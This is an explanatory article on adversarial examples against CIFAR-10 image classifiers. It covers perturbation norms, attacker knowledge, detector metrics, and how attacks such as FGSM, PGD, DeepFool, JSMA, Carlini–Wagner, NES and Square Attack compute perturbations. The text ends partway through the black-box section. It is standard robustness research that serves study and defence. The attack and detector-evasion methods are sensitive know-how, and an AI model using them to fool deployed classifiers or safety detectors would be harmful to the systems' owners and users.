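# Adversarial examples on CIFAR-10: attacks on image classifiers and attempts to detect them

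## What is an adversarial example, and why is CIFAR-10 the usual test?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give the wrong answer. With images, the alteration is usually too faint for people to notice. For example, a photograph of a frog may look unchanged, but the model now labels it a truck. Researchers have studied such images since 2013, and much of what they know comes from experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

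The models in these experiments are classifiers: neural networks that take the pixel values of an image and return one label from a fixed list. The last layer of the network computes a raw score for each class, the logit, which may be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If Z(x)ᵢ is the logit of class i for the image x, the probability of that class is

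F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

and the label C(x) is the class with the highest probability. Suppose there are only three classes, cat, dog and frog, with logits 4, 2 and 1. Softmax gives them about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the label is "cat". Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so an attacker who wants a different label has to push some other logit above the cat's.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition. For a natural image x with correct label y, a distance measure D and a small number ε, an image x′ is an adversarial example for a classifier C if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and C(x′) ≠ y. Many papers also require that the classifier label x correctly. The number ε is called the perturbation budget. Without this limit, an attacker could paste a picture of a truck over a frog, and the definition would count the correct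 answer, "truck", as an error. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark for classifiers under attack, therefore uses budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same for every image within ε of the original.

An untargeted attack seeks any wrong label, while a targeted attack seeks one that the attacker chose in advance. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so an untargeted attack can succeed with any of nine labels and a targeted attack with only one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore advises that success is more impressive for a targeted attack, and that resistance to untargeted attacks is harder for a defender to show.

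### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change to an image, measured by Euclidean length, that would make a network give it a label of their choosing. They tried this on handwritten digits, on the large photograph collection ImageNet and on a network that others had trained on YouTube images. For every image, they found an adversarial example that was close to the original and looked similar. In one demonstration, they made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a series of photographs as ostriches. The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in a standard image file.

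Small crafted changes fool a classifier far more effectively than random noise does. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of digits that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Crafted changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Adversarial digits that they computed for one small network also fooled another of a different size 20% of the time, while larger random noise never fooled it.

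Biggio, Corona and colleagues wrote the other founding paper of 2013, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (a conference paper that they posted online in 2017), but their interest was security. Their distance limit represented the attacker's effort, and the change didn't have to be invisible. They made a simple classifier mistake a handwritten 3 for a 7, then attacked software that detects malicious PDF files. A linear detector almost always classified a malicious file as harmless after they added five to ten keywords to it.

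Research on the wider subject began before 2013. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, complain that newcomers date it from the conference version of Szegedy's paper in 2014, although researchers had shown by 2004 that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past a linear filter. If linear filters have the weakness, depth cannot be its cause. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced a quick one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method, makes the same point about linear image classifiers. Theoretical work continues with *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which makes the claim in its title about the type of network that researchers have long used for images.

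### CIFAR-10 and MNIST

The 2013 experiments did not use CIFAR-10, though it already existed. It contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists the classes as airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, with 6,000 images of each. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

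CIFAR-10's photographs come from a collection of 80 million tiny images that groups at MIT and NYU had gathered by entering English nouns into search engines. The search terms were very unreliable labels. *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) recounts that Krizhevsky's team paid people by the hour to label a subset, checked every label themselves and removed near-duplicates. They named the result after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which had funded the work. Krizhevsky deliberately kept the classes distinct, leaving out pickup trucks because they might pass for either cars or trucks, but his classifiers still often mistook cats for dogs. They seldom mistook an animal for a vehicle. Ordinary mistakes tend to be between classes that look alike, but an adversarial image can be mistaken for something it doesn't resemble, as in the ostrich example.

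CIFAR-10's makers intended it for evaluating generative models, not for security research, and others later adopted it as a benchmark for classification, according to the University of California, Irvine (UCI), whose repository lists the dataset. The parent collection is no longer available. UCI says it was retracted because images from the web may contain sensitive information.

Researchers use CIFAR-10 to study attacks largely because it requires less computation than datasets with larger images. Computing an adversarial example means running the network many times for a single image. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the computation grows in proportion to the number of test images and steeply with the size of the model. For that reason, its experiments used only 1,000 test images, even though the images were small. Attacks on ImageNet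 require even more computation, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gives as its reason for using only a subset of ImageNet while running full experiments on CIFAR-10.

MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, requires even less computation than CIFAR-10. It has 70,000 greyscale images of 28×28 pixels, or 784 numbers each. But it is too easy, and results on it can be misleading. The standard networks in *Obfuscated Gradients* reached 99.3% accuracy on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 and 78% on ImageNet. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) found that defences whose inventors had tested them only on MNIST typically did badly on CIFAR-10. They attributed one of these failures to the margins of MNIST digits, which are almost always exactly black, so an attack that changes them leaves an obvious trace. Photographs have no blank margin, and the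 trace disappeared on CIFAR-10. They recommended against relying on MNIST alone.

Classifiers have since cut their error on clean CIFAR-10 images to about half a percent, leaving little room for improvement on plain recognition. Attacks lowered the accuracy of the top model on the 2021 RobustBench leaderboard from 92% to 67%. By then there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and using the same dataset as other researchers had become valuable in itself. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) gives the ready supply of benchmarks, attacks and defended models as its reason for working on image classifiers. CIFAR-10 is also common in neighbouring fields. A survey of attacks that copy a model by querying it, *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), counted 38 papers using CIFAR-10 and 21 using MNIST, the next most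 common dataset. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) still describes CIFAR-10 as a baseline for work on robustness.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that results on such small images do not carry over well to larger ones, because gradient-based attacks seem to become easier to detect as resolution rises. It also argues that the changes attackers are usually allowed to make to CIFAR-10 images are unrealistically large, so even simple detectors spot the standard attacks almost perfectly. Those attacks are designed only to fool the classifier, not to evade a detector as well.

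### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers commonly use three measures of how slight a change is. The change is a list of differences d = x′ − x, one for each of the 3,072 values, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute difference. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of d, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The L0 norm counts how many values, or in some papers how many pixels, have changed.

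The most common limit on CIFAR-10 attacks is an L∞ norm of 8/255, which lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value by at most 8 of its 256 levels, about 3% of the range. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by the full amount gives an L2 norm of √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white gives almost the same L2 norm, √3 ≈ 1.73.

| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | L∞ | L2 | L0 (pixels) |
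|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 1,024 |
| One black pixel turns white | 1 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Every value moves by 2.3/255 | 0.009 | 0.50 | 1,024 |

The white pixel is a tiny change by L0 but the largest possible by L∞, so a budget is meaningful only when its norm is stated. The last row corresponds to the other budget that Croce and colleagues use for CIFAR-10, an L2 norm of 0.5. Spread evenly, this budget allows a change of little more than two levels per value, but an attacker can also concentrate it on a few pixels and exceed 8/255 there.

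None of these norms measures what people see. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can produce a large L2 norm but almost no visible difference. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets are a poor match for real threats, but argue that a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against the wider range of changes open to a real attacker. A model that passes the test may still fail against such an attacker, so passing is only a minimum requirement.

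A budget also lets researchers define robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. Computing that share exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and measure the share of images still labeled correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack might fool the classifier on more of the images.

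### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the classifier's parameters and can compute its gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each input value. A black-box attacker has neither, though some can send the model images and observe its outputs. If the defense includes a detector, which is a rule or second model that rejects inputs it classifies as adversarial, the attacker's knowledge of the detector also matters.

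Carlini and Wagner distinguish three cases. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware that there is a detector and attacks the classifier alone. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how its owner trained it, but lacks its parameters and the exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker has all of it, and can search for an image that fools the classifier and the detector together. An attack that someone designs around a particular defence, with either degree of knowledge, is an adaptive attack. (Biggio and Roli use "zero knowledge" for something else, a black-box attacker who can only query the system, so the phrase needs checking from paper to paper.)

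Not knowing a classifier's parameters may hinder an attacker less than expected. In the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues, the limited-knowledge attacker trained a substitute classifier on 100 files, a fifth as many as were used to train the real one, and crafted files to fool the substitute. These files evaded the real classifier only slightly less often than those made by an attacker with full knowledge of it.

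In the zero-knowledge test, the attacker does not know the detector exists. A detector that fails this test needs no further testing, but passing it is little evidence that the detector works. Carlini and colleagues call the test "an absolute bare-minimum" and report that Carlini and Wagner regretted not having said so in 2017, since later papers had begun to cite them to justify running no other test.

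A defender can't count on attackers knowing little, even if real attackers often do. Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that says to assume the enemy knows the design and to rely for security on a key that is easy to replace and impossible to extract. Random numbers that a detector draws anew for each image can serve as such a key, but a fixed secret vector added to the network's output can't, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

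### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each image a score. Scores for clean and adversarial images nearly always overlap, so the detector's owner must choose a threshold for rejecting images. If higher scores mean greater suspicion, the detector rejects images that score above the threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial images it rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images it rejects. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and a detector that rejects every image has a rate of 100% for both.

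The owner can set the threshold using only clean images, by scoring a large number of them and picking the value that 1% exceed. On the CIFAR-10 test set, this means accepting about 100 false alarms in 10,000 images. Even that rate can be too high, because if one image in a thousand is adversarial and the detector catches 99% of those, about ten out of every eleven alarms will be false.

Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful or worthless. Suppose half the test images are adversarial. A detector that catches 20% of them and never rejects a clean image scores 60%. A detector that catches all of them but rejects 80% of the clean images also scores 60%, though it is unusable. They ask authors to report at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. Biggio and colleagues used a stricter limit in 2013, reporting misses at a 0.5% false positive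 rate.

Many papers instead report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. It equals the chance that a random adversarial image gets a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1; a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score clean images higher than adversarial ones. The AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it makes detectors look better than they would be in practice because it averages over all false positive rates, including those too high to be acceptable. If the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.90 catches only about 30% of adversarial images at a 1% false positive rate, and one with an AUC of 0.99 catches about 83%.

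The evasion rate is the natural measure of how well an attack gets past the detector. Among the images that fool the classifier, it is the share that the detector accepts at a stated false positive rate. If the detector catches 30% of those images at a 1% false positive rate, the evasion rate is 70%.

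## How does an attacker with full access compute the perturbation?

Training a neural network involves calculating whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the network's error. An attacker who has the parameters can hold them fixed and do the same calculation for the image's 3,072 colour values. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient, which measures how fast the error would change as each value increased.

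The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, J(x, y) = −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label y. In the earlier example, the network gave "cat" a probability of 84%, so the loss is 0.17. If an attacker lowers that probability to 10%, the loss rises to 2.3.

Attackers set themselves one of two problems. In the fixed-budget form, the attacker chooses ε in advance and does as much damage as possible within it:

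maximise J(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

In the minimum-distance form, the attacker looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to C(x′) ≠ y

A minimum-distance attack nearly always succeeds eventually, and the result of interest is how far it had to move each image. The share of images whose distance exceeds ε is an estimate of robust accuracy at that budget, so the same list of distances gives an estimate for any ε. A fixed-budget attack gives only success or failure for each image and has to be run again for each new ε.

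All the attacks below find only approximate solutions.

### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest attack came out of an argument about why adversarial examples exist at all. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy begin with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights, a change η in the image changes the score by w·η. When no value may move by more than ε, the attacker does best to move every value by the full ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative:

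η = ε · sign(w)

Every value's change now moves the score in the same direction, so with n values and weights of average size m, the score moves by ε·m·n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. With weights averaging 0.01 in size and a budget ε of 8/255, the score moves by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96, although each value contributes only about 0.0003 on average.

Random noise changes the score far less than an attack does, because its contributions mostly cancel. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 8/255, and all the weights are 0.01 in size, the score typically moves by about 0.017, about 55 times less than under the attack. The attacker's advantage grows with the size of the image. A photograph of 299×299 pixels has 268,203 values, so an attacker with the same budget could shift its score by about 84 if the weights were the same size.

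Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they are close enough. Engineers prefer components that behave almost linearly, such as the ReLU, which passes on a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, because networks built from them are easier to train. The attacker can therefore treat the loss as linear around the image and use its gradient in place of the weights. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

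x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

It takes a single gradient computation. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, the method raised one network's error rate to 87.15%, and the network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. (The images had first gone through preprocessing that left the values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this ε is not comparable with 8/255 on ordinary images.)

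Studies disagree on whether the success of FGSM shows that the linear explanation is right. Goodfellow and his co-authors took it as evidence, and a later measurement by Carlini and Wagner also supports the explanation. When they moved in a straight line from clean images to adversarial ones, the logit of the target class rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) came to the opposite conclusion. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces joined together, and if the linear explanation were right, an image and its FGSM version would lie on the same piece. They did not, and the path in the FGSM direction crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction.

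The two measurements are compatible because a line can cross many pieces and still be nearly straight overall if the slope changes little at each joint. But the approximation breaks down over longer steps. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that the error rate under FGSM on ImageNet stays between 63% and 69% as the budget grows from 2 to 32 brightness levels. On a linear model, a step sixteen times as long would change the score sixteen times as much. The argument therefore explains well how thousands of tiny changes can add up, but is less useful for explaining the effect of a large step.

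### Taking many small steps: BIM and PGD

If the gradient is reliable only near the point where the attacker computed it, the obvious remedy is to take a short step and compute it again. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method (BIM). Starting from x₀ = x, the attacker repeats

xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇J(xₙ, y)))

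where α is the step size, and clipping returns any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the valid range of brightness, to the nearest permitted value. They used steps of one brightness level and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for a budget of 8. That is enough for a value to travel from the original to the edge of the budget, with a little to spare. Their own tests were on ImageNet, where BIM did better than the single step for budgets below 48 levels.

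Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the iterated attack into what is now the standard one, projected gradient descent (PGD). Its update is

xₙ₊₁ = Π(xₙ + α · sign(∇J(xₙ, y)))

where Π, the projection, moves a point outside the budget to the closest point inside it. Under the L∞ norm, that means treating each value separately. Suppose a colour value is 100 and the budget is 8, so that it must stay between 92 and 108. An attacker who has reached 107 and takes a step of 2 lands on 109, and the projection puts the value back to 108. Under the L2 norm, the attacker instead shrinks the whole change in proportion until its length is ε, and normally steps along the gradient itself and not its sign.

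PGD differs from BIM in its random start. Before the first step, the attacker adds a random number between −ε and +ε to each value, and may repeat the whole attack from several such starts and keep the most damaging result. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a detector paper, lists projection as a second difference. Under L∞, however, BIM already performs this projection when it clips to the budget. Testing a detector on both attacks is therefore nearly the same as testing it on one of them twice.

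Random starts matter because the loss has many local maxima, and an attacker who always starts from the clean image might reach a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The maxima lay in directions nearly at right angles to each other, but their loss values were almost the same. The researchers therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher maxima than PGD does.

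Their results on CIFAR-10 show that extra steps make the attack stronger. With a budget of 8 levels, they attacked a classifier that they had trained on adversarial examples, a defence known as adversarial training. The classifier labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly. FGSM lowered this to 56.1%, PGD with seven steps of 2 levels to 50.0%, and PGD with twenty such steps to 45.8%. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the classifier's robust accuracy by at least ten points.

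### DeepFool: a step to the nearest boundary

FGSM and PGD keep increasing the loss after the label has changed, so they can change the image more than necessary. Suppose the score in the earlier linear model, with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, is the correct class's lead over another class and equals 0.5. An FGSM step of 8/255 lowers the score to −0.46, but a step of just over 4/255 would have brought it to zero.

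DeepFool computes the shorter step. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from the fact that, for a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, the boundary between the two labels is the flat surface where f is zero. The shortest route there runs at right angles to the surface, and there is an exact formula for it:

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

Its length is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂, which in the example is 0.5 / 0.554 ≈ 0.90, against 1.74 for the FGSM step.

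An attacker targeting a CIFAR-10 classifier has nine boundaries to consider, one for each wrong class. Let gₖ be the correct class's logit minus the logit of class k. The attacker treats each gₖ as linear around the current image and estimates the distance to its boundary as gₖ / ‖∇gₖ‖₂. The nearest boundary may not belong to the class with the second-highest logit. Suppose the correct class is cat, and the logits are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for frog. Then gₖ is 2 for dog and 3 for frog. If their gradients have lengths 4 and 10, the estimated distance is 0.5 to the dog boundary and 0.3 to the frog boundary, so the attacker perturbs the image toward the frog boundary.

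Because the real boundaries curve, one step usually doesn't reach them exactly. The attacker recomputes the step from each new point until the label changes, then lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors found that this took fewer than three steps. The method is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change. It is also untargeted, since the geometry of the boundaries determines the new label.

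On two CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool changed images by an average of 2.3% and 3.0% of their Euclidean length, compared with 12% and 13% for FGSM. This comparison is rather unfavourable to FGSM, which is an L∞ method and had to use one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. In L∞, DeepFool's changes were about a third and a half as large as FGSM's, respectively. The optimisation method that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 found changes nearly as small as DeepFool's, but took more than 50 seconds per image on the larger network, compared with 1.1 seconds for DeepFool.

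In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed a single small perturbation that makes a network mislabel most natural images it is added to. It also works on other networks. An attacker who has computed one needs no further gradients. Most detector papers, however, concentrate on perturbations made for one image at a time.

### The saliency-map attack: changing few pixels

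All the attacks so far slightly change almost every input value. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, introduces an attack designed to change as few pixels as possible, each by as much as necessary. In norm terms, the attacker keeps L0 small and leaves L∞ unlimited. It is called the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), after the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input value.

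The attacker picks a target class t and computes two numbers for each input value. The first, a, is the rate at which the output for t grows as the value rises. The second, b, is the sum of the corresponding rates for all other classes. An input value is useful if a is positive and b is negative, and its score is then a × |b|. All other values score zero. These scores form the saliency map.

Few values pass both conditions on their own, so the attacker scores pairs. Papernot and colleagues give an example in which one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Neither passes alone, but together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, which passes both conditions by a wide margin. The attacker sets the best pair to full brightness, removes it from the search, recomputes the derivatives and repeats until the network outputs the target label or the number of changed pixels reaches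 a limit.

On MNIST, with a limit of 14.5% of the pixels, this attack produced the chosen label 97.1% of the time and changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. In an online study, 349 participants still recognised about 90% of digits with up to 14.29% of their pixels altered. The paper has no CIFAR-10 results, and the search takes a lot of computation on larger images. For a CIFAR-10 image, it has to score about 4.7 million pairs of values at every step. Carlini and Wagner could not run it on ImageNet.

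They also found that the scoring is flawed because b counts all wrong classes equally, including those with no chance of being predicted. If changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and that of the least likely class by 15, the attacker skips that pixel, although changing it would have helped. On CIFAR-10, JSMA needed 58 changes on average to reach a randomly chosen label, while their own L0 attack needed 13.

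### The Carlini–Wagner attack

That L0 attack was one of three, for the L0, L2 and L∞ norms, from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which appeared a year before their study of detectors. The L2 version is the one that detector papers mean by "C&W". It is a targeted, minimum-distance attack. The obstacle is the requirement that the label be t, because a label changes all at once and has no useful gradient. Like Szegedy and colleagues before them, they replaced the requirement with a penalty:

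minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term keeps the image close to the original. The second is large when the network is far from outputting the target label, and the constant c sets the balance between them. Their main contribution was the choice of ℓ:

ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The inner part is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. For the earlier cat image, with logits 4, 2 and 1, and the target "frog", this difference is 4 − 1 = 3, so ℓ is 3. As the attacker alters the image, the difference shrinks to zero, then turns negative once "frog" has the highest logit.

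The confidence κ sets how far the target class's score should lead the others. With κ = 0, ℓ stops falling once the frog's score draws level with the highest other score. Only the distance term is then left to reduce, so the search settles just at the boundary. With κ = 5, ℓ keeps falling until the frog's score leads by 5. The network then mislabels the resulting image with high confidence, but the change to the image is larger. Papers write the formula in different ways. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a widely available software library, adds κ to the lead and replaces a negative sum with zero. This raises ℓ by a constant and leaves the attack unchanged. For an untargeted attack, the library uses the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class.

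The attacker also has to find c. If it is too small, the distance term dominates and the image barely changes. If it is too large, the first steps move toward the target label regardless of distance, and the final perturbation is larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that succeeds is usually close to the best. They locate it by binary search, trying a smaller value after a success and a larger one after a failure, and halving the remaining range each time. In their experiments, they tried 20 values of c and ran 10,000 steps of Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, for each. This took 200,000 gradient computations per image, although 1,000 steps per value usually came within 5% of the optimum.

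To keep the result a valid image, the attacker adjusts a set of unrestricted numbers w and computes the colour values from them as x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1). Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every colour value stays between 0 and 1 without clipping, which would interfere with Adam. Image files store whole brightness levels, so the attacker also rounds the values at the end. The changes are so small that rounding can undo the attack, in which case a short search over neighbouring levels restores it.

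#### Why the loss uses logits

Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for ℓ. On MNIST with randomly chosen targets, the logit lead always succeeded, with an average L2 distance of 3.47. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, also always succeeded but needed an average distance of 4.35. Three candidates that used the probabilities after softmax succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time. Carlini and Wagner report the same ranking on CIFAR-10.

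The shape of softmax explains this. As a clean image is changed into an adversarial one, the target's logit rises in nearly a straight line, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is flat near zero and then steep. With only two classes, a target that trails by 14 logits has a probability of about one in a million, and gaining one logit adds another one or two in a million. Near a tie, one logit adds more than 20 percentage points. To move away from the clean image, the attacker needs a c large enough for c·ℓ to outweigh the distance term, and where the curve is flat, that c is enormous. Once the image reaches the steep part, the same c is far too large. Carlini and Wagner measured average gradients of about 2⁻²⁰ near the clean image and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial one, a factor of half a million, so no single constant suits both. Logits, by contrast, vary by only about one order of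 magnitude.

Defensive distillation, a defence from 2015, is the extreme case. Its designers trained a network on the output probabilities of an identical one, dividing the logits by 100 before softmax. They left out the division when using the trained network, so its logits were about 100 times larger than normal. For the cat image they would be 400, 200 and 100, and the probability of "dog" would be about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer working with 32-bit numbers rounds to zero, along with the gradient. Existing attacks had no gradient to follow, and their success rate fell from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the logits instead, and it succeeded on every image. The average distance on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.33 to 0.60, which is still a small change to the image.

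PGD has the same weakness when it uses cross-entropy. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) point out that every term in the gradient of that loss is multiplied by either 1 − p or the probability of a wrong class, so the gradient vanishes as p approaches 1. They divided the logits of a published CIFAR-10 defence on which PGD had been failing by a constant, which cannot change any label, and PGD then found many more adversarial examples. Across 43 defended models, replacing cross-entropy with the logit lead cut the average robust accuracy under the best standard version of PGD from 54.8% to 50.4%. The peaks that PGD finds may all be about equally high, as Mądry and colleagues conjectured, but they are peaks of one particular loss, and an attacker can choose a different one.

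### How the attacks compare

Carlini and Wagner ran most of these methods on the same CIFAR-10 network, which had 80% accuracy on clean images. When attacks could use the easiest wrong label, the average L2 distance was 0.17 for their L2 attack and 0.85 for DeepFool. In L∞, with randomly chosen targets, FGSM reached the target on only 51% of images, even with any ε allowed. Their L∞ attack succeeded on all of them with an average change of 0.013, or about 3.3 brightness levels. The iterated sign method also always succeeded, with an average change of 0.014, and ran about ten times faster. So C&W has a clear advantage under L2, but under L∞ the faster iterated attack does almost as well, at least on an undefended network.

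| Attack | Norm | Form | Gradient steps | Typical CIFAR-10 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L∞ | Fixed budget | 1 | ε = 8/255 |
| BIM | L∞ | Fixed budget | 10 | ε = 8/255, step 1/255 |
| PGD | L∞, also L2 | Fixed budget | 7 to 20, sometimes with restarts | ε = 8/255, step 2/255, random start |
| DeepFool | L2 | Minimum distance | Usually under 3, each with a gradient for all ten classes | Final change lengthened by 2% |
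| JSMA | L0 | Few changes, up to a limit | One per pair of values changed | None in the original paper; on MNIST, full brightness and at most 14.5% of pixels |
| C&W (L2) | L2 | Minimum distance | Up to 200,000 | κ = 0, 20 search steps for c, 10,000 Adam steps each |

FGSM is now useful only as a first check, to catch defences that fail immediately. Mądry and colleagues mention a paper that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. No classifier could really be that accurate at this budget, because an attacker who may change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a plain grey square. JSMA is also useful only as a first check, and Carlini and Wagner left both attacks out of their 2017 tests of detectors because they considered them too weak. DeepFool estimates distances quickly, but the gap between 0.85 and 0.17 makes it a poor basis for any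 claim of robustness. BIM adds little to a test that already includes PGD.

PGD and C&W are still the usual benchmarks. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection* describes C&W that way, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD the standard attack for evaluating defences. Neither is reliable on default settings. Croce and Hein showed that a badly chosen step size or loss can make PGD fail, and they built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning, as a minimum test for classifiers. An attacker who also wants to evade a detector has to include the detector's score in the loss.

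## How does an attacker manage without the model's gradients, and can its queries give it away?

Every attack in the previous section needs the network's gradients, and therefore its parameters. But a company that sells image classification over the internet keeps the parameters on its own servers. Customers send an image and get back either a probability for each class or only the most likely label. An attacker with the same access has to compute gradients on another model or use the answers to work out how to change the image.

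### Attacking a substitute

Adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another, as Szegedy and colleagues found with images of digits in 2013. According to *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021), they transfer even between networks with very different structures, if the networks were trained on similar data. An attacker can therefore train a substitute network, run PGD or C&W on it and send the resulting image to the target.

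CIFAR-10's training images are public, so anyone can train a substitute for a CIFAR-10 classifier. If the training data are secret, the attacker can generate synthetic images, have the target label them and train the substitute on those labels. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, noted that this method worked on MNIST but that nobody had yet shown that it worked on images as varied as CIFAR-10's.

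Researchers disagree about how often transfer succeeds. Brendel and his co-authors mention success rates of up to 100% in some settings, when the attacker computes one image against several substitutes at once. In *Blacklight* (2020), Li, Shan and colleagues call the success rates low, especially for targeted attacks and larger models. Both can be right, since the result depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target. It also depends on how the target was trained. Models trained on adversarial examples computed for several other models did very well against transferred images in a 2017 competition.

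### Using the scores

If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can use them to estimate the gradient. The simplest way is to raise one colour value slightly, send the image and see how much the loss changes. Repeating this for every value in a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 queries, plus one for the unchanged image, so twenty steps of PGD would take more than 60,000 queries.

An attack called NES, after "natural evolution strategies", needs far fewer because it changes all the values at once. The attacker adds n different patterns of random noise u₁, …, uₙ to the image, scaled by a small number σ, and estimates the gradient as

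∇J ≈ (1/σn) Σᵢ J(x + σuᵢ, y) · uᵢ

The average weights each pattern by the loss it produced, so patterns that raise the loss pull the average in their direction, while the irrelevant parts of the noise tend to cancel. The attacker then uses this estimate to take an ordinary PGD step. For a targeted attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports about 900 queries, and Li and colleagues measured a median of 1,961. Both allowed an L∞ change of 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels, which is more than the usual 8.

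*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients. It uses random search, trying random changes to the image and keeping each one only if it shrinks the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. Most random changes are useless, so the method depends on proposing good ones.

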